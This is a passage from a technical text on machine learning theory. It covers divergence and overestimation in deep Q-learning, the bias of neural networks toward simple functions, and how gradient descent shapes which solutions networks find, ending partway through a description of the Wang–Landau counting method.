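The deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play many Atari games, combines all three ingredients. It also learns from a store of past experience, which makes its data even more off-policy. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN on 57 games, with 336 settings per game and three runs per setting. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and $\gamma$ was 0.99, so no true Q-value could exceed 100 in absolute value. They used the term "soft divergence" for estimates that exceeded this bound.

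No run diverged without bound, but 61% of those with plain Q-learning diverged softly. Estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100. Runs with unrealistic values tended to play worse, although some played well with estimates around 1,000, presumably because the estimates still ranked the actions roughly correctly. Reducing the bootstrapping made soft divergence much less common. With plain Q-learning, 94% of runs diverged softly when the target used one real reward before the estimate, and 21% when it used ten. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) also found divergence to be rare in smaller controlled tests.

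One common remedy is a target network, a copy of the network that supplies the targets and is updated only at intervals. It reduced soft divergence on Atari but does not always prevent divergence. In the two-state example, a frozen copy with $w = 10$ gives a target of 19.8. Training moves the learner's $w$ to 19.8, the copy is updated to match, and the next target is 39.2. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that DQN's remedies made learning stable enough in practice but did not remove the instability.

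Correcting the overestimation that the maximum causes also helped. In a table, the overestimation comes from random outcomes, but Thrun and Schwartz showed that approximation errors cause it even in a deterministic environment. If $n$ equally good actions have independent errors uniformly distributed between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the target is too high by $\gamma\varepsilon(n-1)/(n+1)$ on average. In their worst case, with five actions and a reward of 1 at the end of a 60-step path, they expect learning to fail unless $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.009. In their simulated robot task, one type of network often produced values more than 10 above their targets, although the largest possible reward was 1.

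### The kernel analysis of deep Q-learning

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, put the three ingredients into one equation. If $Q$ is the list of all current estimates, an average update changes it, to first order, to

$$Q' = Q + \eta\,K D\,(\mathcal{T}Q - Q).$$

Here $\mathcal{T}Q$ is the list of bootstrapped targets, $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the share of the data that each state-action pair receives, and $K$ spreads each correction to the other pairs. Since the three parts multiply, a fault in one can amplify a fault in another. Suppose some pairs are missing from the data. A table leaves their values where they started, which is inaccurate but doesn't make learning unstable. A network that generalises strongly may raise them when it raises the values of other pairs. Bootstrapping then carries the inflated values into the targets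 for other pairs, and the next updates raise the missing pairs' values again.

Achiam and colleagues also proved a condition that rules this out for a fixed kernel. If the data cover all pairs equally and the steps are small enough, learning converges when the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries in each row of $K$ sum to at most $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$ times the diagonal entry. At $\gamma = 0.99$ that is about 0.5%, so a learner that meets the condition is almost a table. They call the condition extremely restrictive, but a learner that fails it may still converge. In the three-state example, B's row fails at any discount factor, since 0.8 and 0.6 add up to more than 1.

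They then measured the kernels of untrained networks on data from three simulated robots. Deeper networks had larger off-diagonal entries relative to the diagonal, while width made no clear difference. These measurements don't explain why soft divergence under plain Q-learning on Atari rose from 53% for the smallest networks to 67% for larger ones, since those networks differed in width and not in depth. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to behave more like tables and diverge less. The larger networks played better even though they diverged more often.

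Achiam and colleagues also tried cancelling the interference. Their algorithm adjusts the errors in each batch of data so that, after the kernel has spread them, every prediction in the batch moves by the intended amount. It learned stably on standard robot tasks without a target network, though it still diverged occasionally with one common type of unit. The three-state example suggests why this can't be a complete solution. If A and B are in the batch, the linear learner has to change its weights to (0.5, −0.67) to move A by 0.5 and keep B at 0. This also shifts C, which is outside the batch, by −0.67, whereas the ordinary update would have left C unchanged.

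*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) describes a conflict between generalisation and stability in widely used reinforcement learning algorithms. Measurements of interference in trained agents provide evidence about how this conflict is resolved in neural networks.

### Targets that no single policy can reach

Sharing parameters can also make the targets wrong even when learning does not diverge. The learner picks the best next action separately for every target. A table can store any combination of these choices, but shared parameters may make some combinations impossible. The learner may then base its values on choices that no setting of its parameters can produce together, an error that Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier call delusional bias in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*.

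The example has four states in a row and no discounting. In each state the agent can advance or stop. Advancing in every state earns 2 at the end. Stopping in the first state earns 0.3 and, with probability 0.1, moves the agent to the fourth state, where it can still collect the 2. Under the features used, advancing is worth $0.8\theta_1$ in the second state and $-\theta_1$ in the third, while stopping is worth 0 in both. The agent can therefore advance in the second state only if $\theta_1$ is positive, and in the third only if it is negative, so no parameter setting lets it advance through the whole row. The best policy it can represent stops in the first state and collects the 2 whenever it lands in the fourth, for an average of 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

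Q-learning learns a policy worth only 0.3. When $\theta_1$ is negative, advancing in the third state has a high estimated value, so the target for advancing in the second state is also high. But the kernel between these two entries is −0.8, so raising the value in the second state lowers the value in the third, on which the target depends. The updates settle with $\theta_1$ near −0.24. The estimated value of advancing in the fourth state is also $-\theta_1$, so it is about 0.24 instead of 2. This is just below the estimated value of stopping there, so the agent stops and misses the reward.

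Lu and colleagues show that delusional bias can also cause divergence, and that correcting the bias removes the divergence. Their correction stores several values for each state-action pair, records which parameter settings would make the choices each value assumes, and discards contradictory combinations. They prove that this method finds the best policy the parameters can represent when the values are stored in a table and only the policies are restricted. They argue that any learner with fixed, finite capacity, including a deep network, faces such conflicts for some sets of states, but their proof does not show how often the conflicts arise in practice.

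## Why most weight settings compute simple functions

Shared weights spread each update to other inputs, but a large network can still store arbitrary labels one by one, as a table does. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by training standard image networks on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, after giving every training image a random label. A version of the Inception network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% training accuracy on both the random labels and the true ones. Its accuracy on test images was 85.8% after training on true labels and 9.8%, about chance level, after training on random ones.

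With the same training settings, fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. The networks also fitted their training labels when random noise replaced the photographs. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, an Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

Something must therefore steer the same network away from memorising when the labels are true. Regularisation, meaning extra measures against overfitting, explains only a little of this. Inception scored 89.1% on the test set with a penalty on large weights and random cropping of the images, compared with 85.8% without either. The network can also represent functions that memorise. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out, a network limited to simple functions would have made many errors on the random training labels.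 So the explanation has to concern how likely the network is to arrive at functions that memorise.

### From weights to functions

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) study the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of a model's parameters to the function the model computes. Drawing the parameters at random produces each function $f$ with some probability $P(f)$. This distribution is the model's prior over functions.

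A table for the form with seven tick-boxes has 128 yes/no entries, and each way of filling them in gives a different function. Filling them in by coin flips therefore gives every function the same probability, $2^{-128}$. This is the prior of the unbiased learner that did no better than chance.

A network's map is many-to-one, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. Some functions may take up far more of the weight space than others. Once the labels $S$ are known, the probability of each function that fits them is

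$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

where $P(S)$ is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. The labels eliminate functions but do not change the relative odds of those that remain, so any preference among them comes from the prior.

### A single unit worked by hand

The smallest example is one unit whose inputs are two tick boxes on a form. It outputs yes if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is above zero, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 for a ticked box and 0 otherwise. The two weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, which is symmetric about zero. An empty form always gives a sum of zero, so the unit outputs no.

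| Forms that get a yes | Weights that produce this | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both negative | 1/4 |
| First box only | First positive, second negative and larger in size | 1/8 |
| Second box only | Second positive, first negative and larger in size | 1/8 |
| First box only, both boxes | Second negative, first positive and larger in size | 1/8 |
| Second box only, both boxes | First negative, second positive and larger in size | 1/8 |
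| All except the empty form | Both positive | 1/4 |

A table would give each of the 16 possible functions a probability of 1/16. Among the network's weight settings, ten of them never occur, and two have a probability of 1/4 each. Suppose the form with only the first box ticked is labelled yes. The functions that fit this label have a total probability of 1/2, and those that also output yes when both boxes are ticked have 3/8. The chance of a yes on that unseen form is therefore 3/4, compared with 1/2 for a table. This preference comes entirely from counting weight settings, without any training.

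In the table above, the number of forms that get a yes is 0, 1, 2 or 3, with probability 1/4 each. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved the general case in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*. For a single unit with $n$ boxes and no added constant, every count from 0 to $2^n - 1$ has probability $2^{-n}$, provided that flipping the sign of any weight leaves the distribution unchanged. The proof is that, once the sizes of the weights are fixed, each of the $2^n$ patterns of signs gives a different count, and all the patterns are equally likely.

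With seven boxes, the function that always outputs no has a probability of 1/128, compared with $2^{-128}$ for a randomly filled table. The unit can compute only seven functions with exactly one yes, and together they also have a probability of 1/128. Many more functions have about 64 yeses, so each has a much lower probability on average. The bias therefore favours functions with low entropy, meaning that one answer dominates.

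The 2019 paper also proves that additional layers strengthen this bias in infinitely wide networks of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. If the units have added constants, this result requires the constants to be fairly large or the network to be fairly deep. In very deep networks, the two constant functions have almost all the probability. The only exception Mingard and colleagues found was a single unit with inputs coded as −1 and 1 and no added constant. It gives opposite answers to opposite forms, so exactly half its outputs are yes. Adding layers quickly restores the bias.

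A preference for lopsided functions cannot by itself explain good predictions on tasks where both answers are common. A function that copies one of the boxes is very simple, yet it has 64 yeses and 64 noes, which gives it the highest possible entropy. In random samples of single units, the seven functions of this kind were the most probable of those with 64 yeses. Entropy cannot capture this second preference, so capturing it requires a more general measure of simplicity.

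### Measuring simplicity by description length

A function on the seven-box form can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, one for each way of filling in the form. The Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A short loop can print 128 zeros, but most strings have no pattern, so the program has to contain the string itself. Changing the programming language changes $K$ by at most a constant that does not depend on the string.

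No program can compute $K$ for every string, so researchers use stand-ins based on compression. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a version of Lempel–Ziv complexity, which splits a string into words, ending each one as soon as it can no longer be copied from earlier in the string. The score is the average number of words from reading the string forwards and backwards, multiplied by $\log_2$ of the string's length, a factor of 7 here. An alternating string splits into three words, 0, 1 and a copied remainder, so it scores 21. Constant strings score 7 by definition. The score depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, which is not a property of the function. However, the size of the smallest logical formula for the function and the function's sensitivity to changes in the input gave similar patterns.

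If someone feeds random bits to a universal computer as a program, any particular program of $l$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-l}$. A string's description length $K$ is the length of its shortest program, so the string appears with probability at least $2^{-K}$. Leonid Levin proved that this probability is also at most a constant multiple of $2^{-K}$.

A neural network is not a universal computer, but Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker result for ordinary computable maps. Anyone who has the map can run it on every input, count how often each output $x$ appears, and give frequent outputs short codewords. A standard code uses about $1 - \log_2 P(x)$ bits for $x$. The codeword and some fixed instructions together make a program that prints $x$, so $K(x)$ cannot be much larger than this if the map itself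 has a short description. Rearranging the inequality and replacing $K$ with a computable stand-in $\tilde K$ gives, for a network's functions,

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-(a\tilde K(f) + b)}.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the map and the stand-in but not on $f$. The argument requires a map that is simple to describe and non-linear, with many outputs and many more inputs than outputs. The map must also not produce mostly pseudorandom outputs, such as the digits of π, which have short programs but score as incompressible under the stand-in. This condition is the least understood. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that networks meet all these conditions, since a short procedure can compute a function from given weights.

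The bound is proven for true Kolmogorov complexity, up to unknown constants. Replacing true complexity with the stand-in is an approximation, which Dingle and colleagues tested on several systems, including RNA folding and a model of plant growth. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* notes that many simple outputs have low probability, so they can lie far below the bound.

The bound also does not prove that a network is biased. Dingle and colleagues estimate $a$ as $\log_2$ of the number of outputs divided by the largest complexity. With $b = 0$, the bound is then $2^{-128}$ for the most complex seven-box function and higher for all others. A table gives every function a probability of exactly $2^{-128}$, so it satisfies the bound for every function without being biased. If a map is biased and meets the conditions, the bound implies that its most probable outputs are simple.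 Dingle and colleagues also used a map built from a random matrix, which takes a lot of information to describe. Fewer than 0.1% of its outputs received half the inputs, so it was biased, but those outputs were not especially simple. Establishing whether neural networks are biased requires a proof, as for the single unit, or experiments.

### Sampling random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues drew random weights for a network with seven yes/no inputs and two layers of 40 ReLU units, and recorded which function each draw produced. Their largest sample had ten billion draws. Some functions came up many times, although even a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no repeats if all $2^{128}$ functions were equally likely. All the frequent functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity.

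The $r$-th most frequent function had a probability close to $1/(88.7\,r)$, where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of $2^{128}$. The most common function therefore had a probability of about 1%. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude across all functions, but this extrapolates the formula to probabilities far too small to measure with ten billion draws. Changing the distribution of the weights made little difference.

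For larger networks, they estimated probabilities from the known behaviour of infinitely wide networks. They took 10,000 images from each of three collections, sorted them into two classes and replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones. The probability $P(S)$ that random weights reproduce all the training labels fell by many orders of magnitude as this share grew. Weight settings that memorise random labels exist, as Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows, but they occupy a far smaller part of the weight space than settings that fit the true labels.

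A theorem connects $P(S)$ to errors on new inputs. Suppose the $m$ training examples are a random sample, and someone draws weights at random from those that fit them. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of sample, the expected error $\epsilon$ satisfies

$$-\ln(1-\epsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}.$$

With 64 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, a table has $P(S) = 2^{-64}$, and the theorem guarantees only that its error is below 56%, which is worse than guessing. If a network had a $2^{-16}$ chance of producing the same labels, the bound would be 26%. For a convolutional network, a type designed for images, Valle Pérez and colleagues obtained an error bound of 13.4% on handwritten digits, where the actual error was 2.3%. On CIFAR10 the bound was 48.5%, barely better than guessing between two classes, and the actual error was 32%. These bounds assume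 that training finds functions with roughly the same probabilities as random sampling.

### Weakening the bias with larger weights

Simplicity correlates with success, but some other property of networks could be responsible. To test this, Mingard and colleagues varied the strength of the simplicity bias in their 2025 experiments on the seven-box form. They used ten layers of units with the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and raised the scale of the random initial weights from 1 to 8.

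In a deep tanh network with small weights, differences between inputs shrink from layer to layer, until all inputs produce nearly the same output. With large weights, the differences grow until similar inputs produce unrelated outputs, which physicists call the chaotic regime. Mingard, Rees and colleagues work out the extreme case in their 2023 preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* As the width, the depth and the scale of the weights all go to infinity, the outputs for different inputs become independent, and the network's prior gives every function the same probability, exactly as a table's does.

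By contrast, multiplying the input to a ReLU unit by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. If the units have no added constants, scaling up all the weights therefore changes the size of the final output but never its sign, so every yes/no answer stays the same. In the experiments, the bias of ReLU networks barely changed with the scale of the weights.

At scale 8, the tanh network was still strongly biased towards simple functions, and the simplest were about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. But this bias was too weak to offset the number of complex functions, since the number with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each function has a probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, every level of complexity has about the same total probability. This is roughly what happened at scale 1. If the probability falls only as $2^{-0.8K}$, for example, the total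 for each level grows as $2^{0.2K}$, so a random draw is 1,024 times as likely to have complexity 100 as complexity 50.

After training on 64 labels, the network that started at scale 8 made many more errors on simple targets than the one that started at scale 1. The scale-8 network usually learned functions more complex than the target, while the scale-1 network usually learned slightly simpler ones. Both did badly on very complex targets.

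Mingard and colleagues also tried discarding every solution above a chosen complexity. As they raised this limit beyond the complexity of the target, the unbiased learner's error rose steadily. The scale-1 network's error hardly changed, because the network rarely produced complex functions even when they were allowed. A learner like this can fit random labels and still generalise because complex functions remain available but have little weight in its prior.

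The journal's published *Peer Review File* records a dispute over how widely these results apply. One referee called a ten-layer network on seven yes/no inputs "extremely unrealistic" and recommended rejection. Mingard and colleagues replied that the system is a deliberate simplification, that it still has $2^{128}$ possible functions and can easily overfit, and that calculations for infinitely wide networks give very similar results. They also trained tanh networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR10, where larger initial weights and more layers again led to worse generalisation. They could measure how the prior shifts towards complex functions in these networks, but they could calculate which functions training should find only for the small system.

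### The volume around a solution

Nobody can list the functions a large language model could compute and count how often each appears. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, instead measures the volume $V(\varepsilon)$ of weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of a given solution's. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this volume falls roughly as $\varepsilon^\lambda$, apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and its value around a particular solution is the local learning coefficient. A low value means that many nearby settings do almost equally well.

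Three loss functions of two weights, each between −1 and 1, illustrate the difference.

| Loss | Share of settings with loss below 0.0001 | Share with loss below 0.000001 | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | 0.0079% | 0.000079% | 1 |
| $w_1^2$ | 1% | 0.1% | 1/2 |
| $(w_1w_2)^2$ | 5.6% | 0.79% | 1/2 |

In the first case, both weights have to be close to zero. In the second, only $w_1$ matters. In the third, two weights in successive layers multiply each other and the correct output is zero, so either weight can take any value as long as the other is small enough. Overlaps like this are common in neural networks, so counting the weights overstates how much information a solution needs.

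*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects this volume to description length. A sender can transmit a dataset in two parts, first a model's weights to limited precision, then the data in a code based on the model's predictions. If a solution occupies a large volume, rough values for the weights are enough, and the first part is short. With $n$ examples, the useful tolerance is of order $1/n$. Urdshals and colleagues prove that some two-part code exceeds the ideal length by $\lambda\log n$, plus smaller terms. The proof assumes independent examples and a model that can represent the true distribution exactly.

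They then compared estimates of the local learning coefficient with compressibility in Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion weights, at different stages of training. Models with higher estimates could generally be compressed less before their loss rose by a set amount. When the researchers compressed the models by storing each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. The true coefficients of such large models are unknown, so this agreement is also an independent check on the estimates.

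In this theory, a solution is simple if the architecture gives it a large volume, so the link between simplicity and volume is partly a matter of definition. This doesn't imply that the solution also has a short description in an ordinary programming language. The experiments on small networks support that further claim because they measure simplicity by Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is calculated without using the network's weights.

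### What is proved for wide networks

Infinitely wide networks can be analysed exactly, but the results depend on how the weights scale with width. If the scaling keeps the update kernel fixed, learning some simple rules provably takes more examples than any polynomial in the number of inputs. One such rule is parity, which tests whether an odd number of certain inputs are 1. A small network can compute parity, so this limit doesn't capture everything that real networks can represent.

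Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, study a different scaling, called mean-field, in which the output is an average over $N$ hidden units and the data can change what the typical unit computes. They measure the complexity of a target by its reduced entropy,

$$s = -\frac{1}{N}\log \Pr(\text{loss} \le \varepsilon),$$

in the limit of large $N$, where the probability is over random weights. A wide network thus comes within $\varepsilon$ of the target with probability of roughly $e^{-Ns}$. The value of $s$ is finite for every target, since a network can memorise all $2^d$ answers on $d$ boxes, but memorising may cost as much as order $2^d$ per unit.

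Their theorem concerns families of targets with growing $d$ and networks of fixed depth. An infinitely wide network can learn such a family from a number of examples polynomial in $d$ exactly when some network of polynomial size computes the targets with vanishing error. Both conditions are equivalent to $s$ growing only polynomially. To prove that a small network is sufficient, they copy each of its units many times, with slight noise, inside a wide one, which shows that random weights have a reasonable chance of landing near the target. To prove the converse, they select polynomially many units from the infinite network and show that these give nearly the same output on every input.

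For these networks, then, the prior gives higher probability to functions that a small network can compute than to a table-like list of arbitrary answers. The theorem covers bounded activation functions such as tanh but not ReLU, and its constants are far from practical. It also assumes a learner that samples weights according to their prior probability and how well they fit the data, and Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that training algorithms in general find such weights.

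## What gradient descent adds to the preference for simple functions

If someone draws random weights until a set fits the data, the outcome depends only on how much of the weight space each function occupies. Gradient descent starts from one point and moves downhill, so the outcome also depends on the path. A trained network's inductive bias can therefore come from how much weight space each function occupies, the path training takes, or both.

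A linear learner with two weights shows how the path gradient descent takes can create a preference among solutions that fit the data equally well. Suppose its only training input has features (1, 2) and label 5. Any weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ fit, including (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0). For an unseen input with features (2, −1), these three predict 0, 5 and 10. Random sampling could return any of them, but gradient descent from zero always returns (1, 2), because the gradient is a multiple of (1, 2) at every step and the weights never move in another direction. Of all the weights that fit, (1, 2) has the smallest sum of squares. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Johannsen, 2026) describes this preference for small weights as a general result for linear models.

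### Smooth patterns before fine detail

The path also passes through different functions in a particular order. Let $e$ be the list of errors on the training inputs and $K$ the update kernel between them. If the kernel stays fixed, one step of gradient descent on all the examples changes the errors to

$$e' = (I - \eta K)\,e.$$

If a pattern of errors $v$ satisfies $Kv = \mu v$, each step multiplies it by $1 - \eta\mu$, so patterns with a large $\mu$ shrink fastest. In the earlier three-state example, the kernel between states A and B was 0.8, so equal errors at the two states have $\mu = 1.8$ and opposite errors have $\mu = 0.2$. With a step size of 0.5, if both true values are 1, one step cuts both errors from 1 to 0.1. If the true values are 1 and −1, the same reduction takes 22 steps. The learner quickly fits what similar inputs have in common and is slow to fit differences between them.

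For neural networks, this tendency is called spectral bias. Any reasonable function can be written as a sum of waves, and low-frequency waves vary slowly from one input to the next. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) defines spectral bias as the error falling faster at lower frequencies.

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network on a sum of ten sine waves, with 5 to 50 cycles in steps of 5, sampled at 200 points. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest, so the order did not simply follow the size of the error. One reason they give is that a rapidly varying function has to be steep, which requires large weights, and gradient descent increases the weights only gradually.

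They also shifted the trained weights in random directions. The fast waves in the network's output deteriorated much sooner than the slow ones, so the weights that produce fast waves must be finely tuned and occupy little of the weight space. In this case, the path of gradient descent favours the same functions as volume in weight space does.

Rahaman and colleagues then added noise in the form of a wave to the labels of handwritten digits. A slow wave worsened the network's best score on held-out images, while a fast one had little effect. With a fast wave, the error on held-out images fell early in training, when the network had learned the true labels but not yet the wave, and rose again later.

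An accurate image classifier, however, is flat only around the examples of each class and changes sharply between classes. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) confirmed that modern image networks have a spectral bias, but found that changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall and lower frequencies only near examples of each class.

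These results all involve fixed labels. In Q-learning, the bootstrapped targets move during training and can reverse the order of learning.

### Simple statistics before complex ones

Networks may also learn simple statistics of the data before complex ones. For a set of images, the simplest statistics are averages, such as the typical brightness of each pixel, followed by correlations between pairs of pixels, then relations among three or more. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks learn them in this order in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*.

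Belrose and colleagues edited images of one class so that each pixel's values followed the distribution of another class. A dog edited to match the goldfish class gets slightly reddish fur but is still obviously a dog. Between roughly 16 and 4,000 training steps, the networks tended to assign edited images to the class that had supplied the pixel statistics. This tendency was strongest at about 500 steps and disappeared later in training. The researchers also generated artificial images that matched the averages and pairwise correlations of a class but were otherwise as random as possible. To a human, the artificial CIFAR-10 images look nothing like aeroplanes or frogs, but networks classified such images well early in training and badly later on.

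Belrose and colleagues tested Pythia language models on text generated only from the frequencies of single tokens (words or pieces of words) or of adjacent pairs. During training, the models' error on this text first fell and then rose, as it had for images. It later fell again, because the models had learned to pick up the statistics of whatever text they were given.

*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more research on training dynamics, points out that this ordering and spectral bias are separate findings. Spectral bias describes how the learned function varies with its input, while Belrose and colleagues' experiments concern the distribution of the inputs, so evidence for one finding is not automatically evidence for the other.

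### Shared patterns before noise

Networks can memorise random labels, but they learn simple patterns before they memorise. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) found this by comparing training on real data with training on noise. According to the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), simple patterns come first because examples that share a pattern push the weights in the same direction, while the pushes from noisy examples largely cancel out.

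A small linear example shows the mechanism. Suppose 100 training images of one class share a feature, and each image also has a feature of its own. The prediction for image $i$ is $w + v_i$, where $w$ is the weight on the shared feature and $v_i$ is the weight on the image's own feature. Ninety images have the correct label, 1, and ten have the wrong label, −1. All weights start at 0, the step size is 0.01, and every step uses all the images.

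After one step, $w$ is 0.8, because ninety images push it up and ten push it down, while each private weight has moved by only 0.01. The learner now predicts about 0.8 for every image, including the ten with wrong labels. The predictions for those ten turn negative only after 59 steps. Eventually the learner fits all 100 labels exactly, using the private weights to memorise the exceptions, but $w$ is still 0.79, so a new image of this class gets the right answer.

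*How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) describes research in which networks trained on partly wrong labels memorised the wrong labels in a later phase of training and lost some of the accuracy they had reached earlier. Stopping training early can therefore help when many labels are wrong.

In the linear example, the shared weight changes quickly because a hundred images use it, not because the pattern is simple. *Position* raises the possibility that the same is true of networks in general. Gradient descent may favour the patterns that occur most often in the data, and those patterns may be simple because of nature or the way people collect data. If so, gradient descent would learn a complex pattern before a simple one wherever the complex one was more common.

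### After the network fits the data

Gradient descent often continues to change the function after every training example is on the correct side of the boundary. For yes/no tasks with labels $y$ of 1 and −1, a common loss is $\log(1 + e^{-yf(x)})$, which falls towards zero as a correct output grows in size but never reaches it. The weights therefore keep growing. Suppose a linear learner classifies two examples correctly, with outputs of size 1 and 2. If all its weights become ten times as large, the outputs become 10 and 20. Each example's effect on the weight updates shrinks roughly as $e^{-yf(x)}$, so the example nearer the boundary now has about 22,000 times as much effect as the other. Further training moves the boundary away from the nearest examples, and the rest have almost no influence.

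The distance from the boundary to the nearest training example is called the margin. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) cites a 2018 proof by Soudry and colleagues that if a linear boundary can separate the data, gradient descent converges to the one with the largest margin. The loss function has no explicit term that rewards a large margin.

SGD's noise and step size create further biases. *Quintin's Alignment Papers Roundup*, a series on the forum LessWrong, summarises research in which both push the weights towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Flat regions have a large volume, so both effects strengthen the preference that volume already creates.

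Two other phenomena show that a poor fit can give way to a better one. The first is double descent, in which test error falls as networks get larger, rises near the size at which they can just fit the training data, and then falls again. Johannsen notes that researchers have seen the same curve with longer training. Linear learners suggest an explanation for the effect of size. When a linear learner has just enough weights to fit the data, only one setting of them fits, and those weights may be huge. With more weights, many settings fit, and gradient descent from zero finds the one whose weights are smallest overall.

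The second is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does badly on test data for a long time before it starts to generalise. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares this to glass, a liquid that cooled too fast to form crystals. In this account, gradient descent reduces the loss so quickly that the network gets stuck in a fit that does not generalise, although fits that do generalise occupy more volume in weight space. The delay disappeared under a training method built for the study to explore the weight space more evenly, so the path gradient descent takes can also temporarily hinder generalisation.

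### Would random weights do as well?

If volume were the main source of generalisation, random weights that fit the training data should do about as well on test data as trained ones. Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested this idea, which they called the volume hypothesis, in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. Their "guess and check" method draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, and redraws them all until the network classifies every training image correctly. They used LeNet, a small image network with more than 10,000 weights, on between 2 and 32 training images from two classes, and reported test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

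The method cannot go much further. If each guess were a random function, one guess in 65,536 would fit 16 yes/no labels, and one in about 4.3 billion would fit 32.

Chiang and colleagues' result also depended on comparing networks only with others that had a similar training loss, after adjusting for the size of the weights. In their slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they say that without this grouping "SGD would perform much much better", because random sampling mostly finds fits with a higher loss. But reaching a lower loss may be what gradient descent contributes, and the grouping removes that difference.

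Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 2,000 networks trained on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, the same range used for guess and check, it averaged 83.6% on test images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. But these initial weights are unusually large. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, large weights make the loss tiny, so the gradients almost vanish and training stops with a small margin. SGD reached 96.3% with a standard, smaller scale of initial weights. Changing the scale made no difference to guess and check, as expected for a ReLU network.

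Peleg and Hein also ran SGD starting from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted the training data, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. Guess and check rarely finds functions as good as those SGD finds, so the better functions must occupy only a small share of the weight settings that fit the training data.

Widening the network improved results with SGD, which found larger margins in wider networks, but hardly improved random fits. Adding depth made random fits worse and either harmed SGD or made no difference to it. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, though only for very small training sets.

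A theoretical study supports the first conclusion but not the second. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) analyses matrix factorisation, a simplified network whose layers are matrices multiplied together. It proves that guess and check gets worse as these models become wider and better as they become deeper.

*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion from Peleg and Hein. It used methods from physics to estimate how much of the weight space has a given training loss and test performance. On four tasks, the most common low-loss networks did at least as well as networks trained with SGD. The advantage was larger in narrower networks, and in one of its examples it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

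### Counting binary networks

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training images, while Yang and colleagues had used more. Pakman and colleagues tested this on networks whose weights are each either 1 or −1, so that volume can be measured by counting weight settings. Their base model has 75,958 weights and so $2^{75{,}958}$ possible settings. They trained it on 30, 300 or 600 images from ten classes and tested it on 10,000. The images came from MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing.

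Guess and check would never finish on this task. Pakman and colleagues instead used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a material at each energy. Let $g(A,Q)$ be the number of weight settings that get $A$ training images right and have test accuracy $Q$. The algorithm starts with the same estimate of $g$ for every combination and then takes a random walk through the weight settings:

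1. It flips a few weights, typically three to nine, and computes the new values $A'$ and $Q'$.
2. It accepts the change with probability $\min(1,\, g(A,Q)/g(A',Q'))$, using its current estimates. If the new combination seems 100 times as common as the old one, it accepts the change 1% of the time.
3. It multiplies the estimate for the combination where it now stands by a factor $f$, which starts at about 2.718. This makes a return to that combination less likely.

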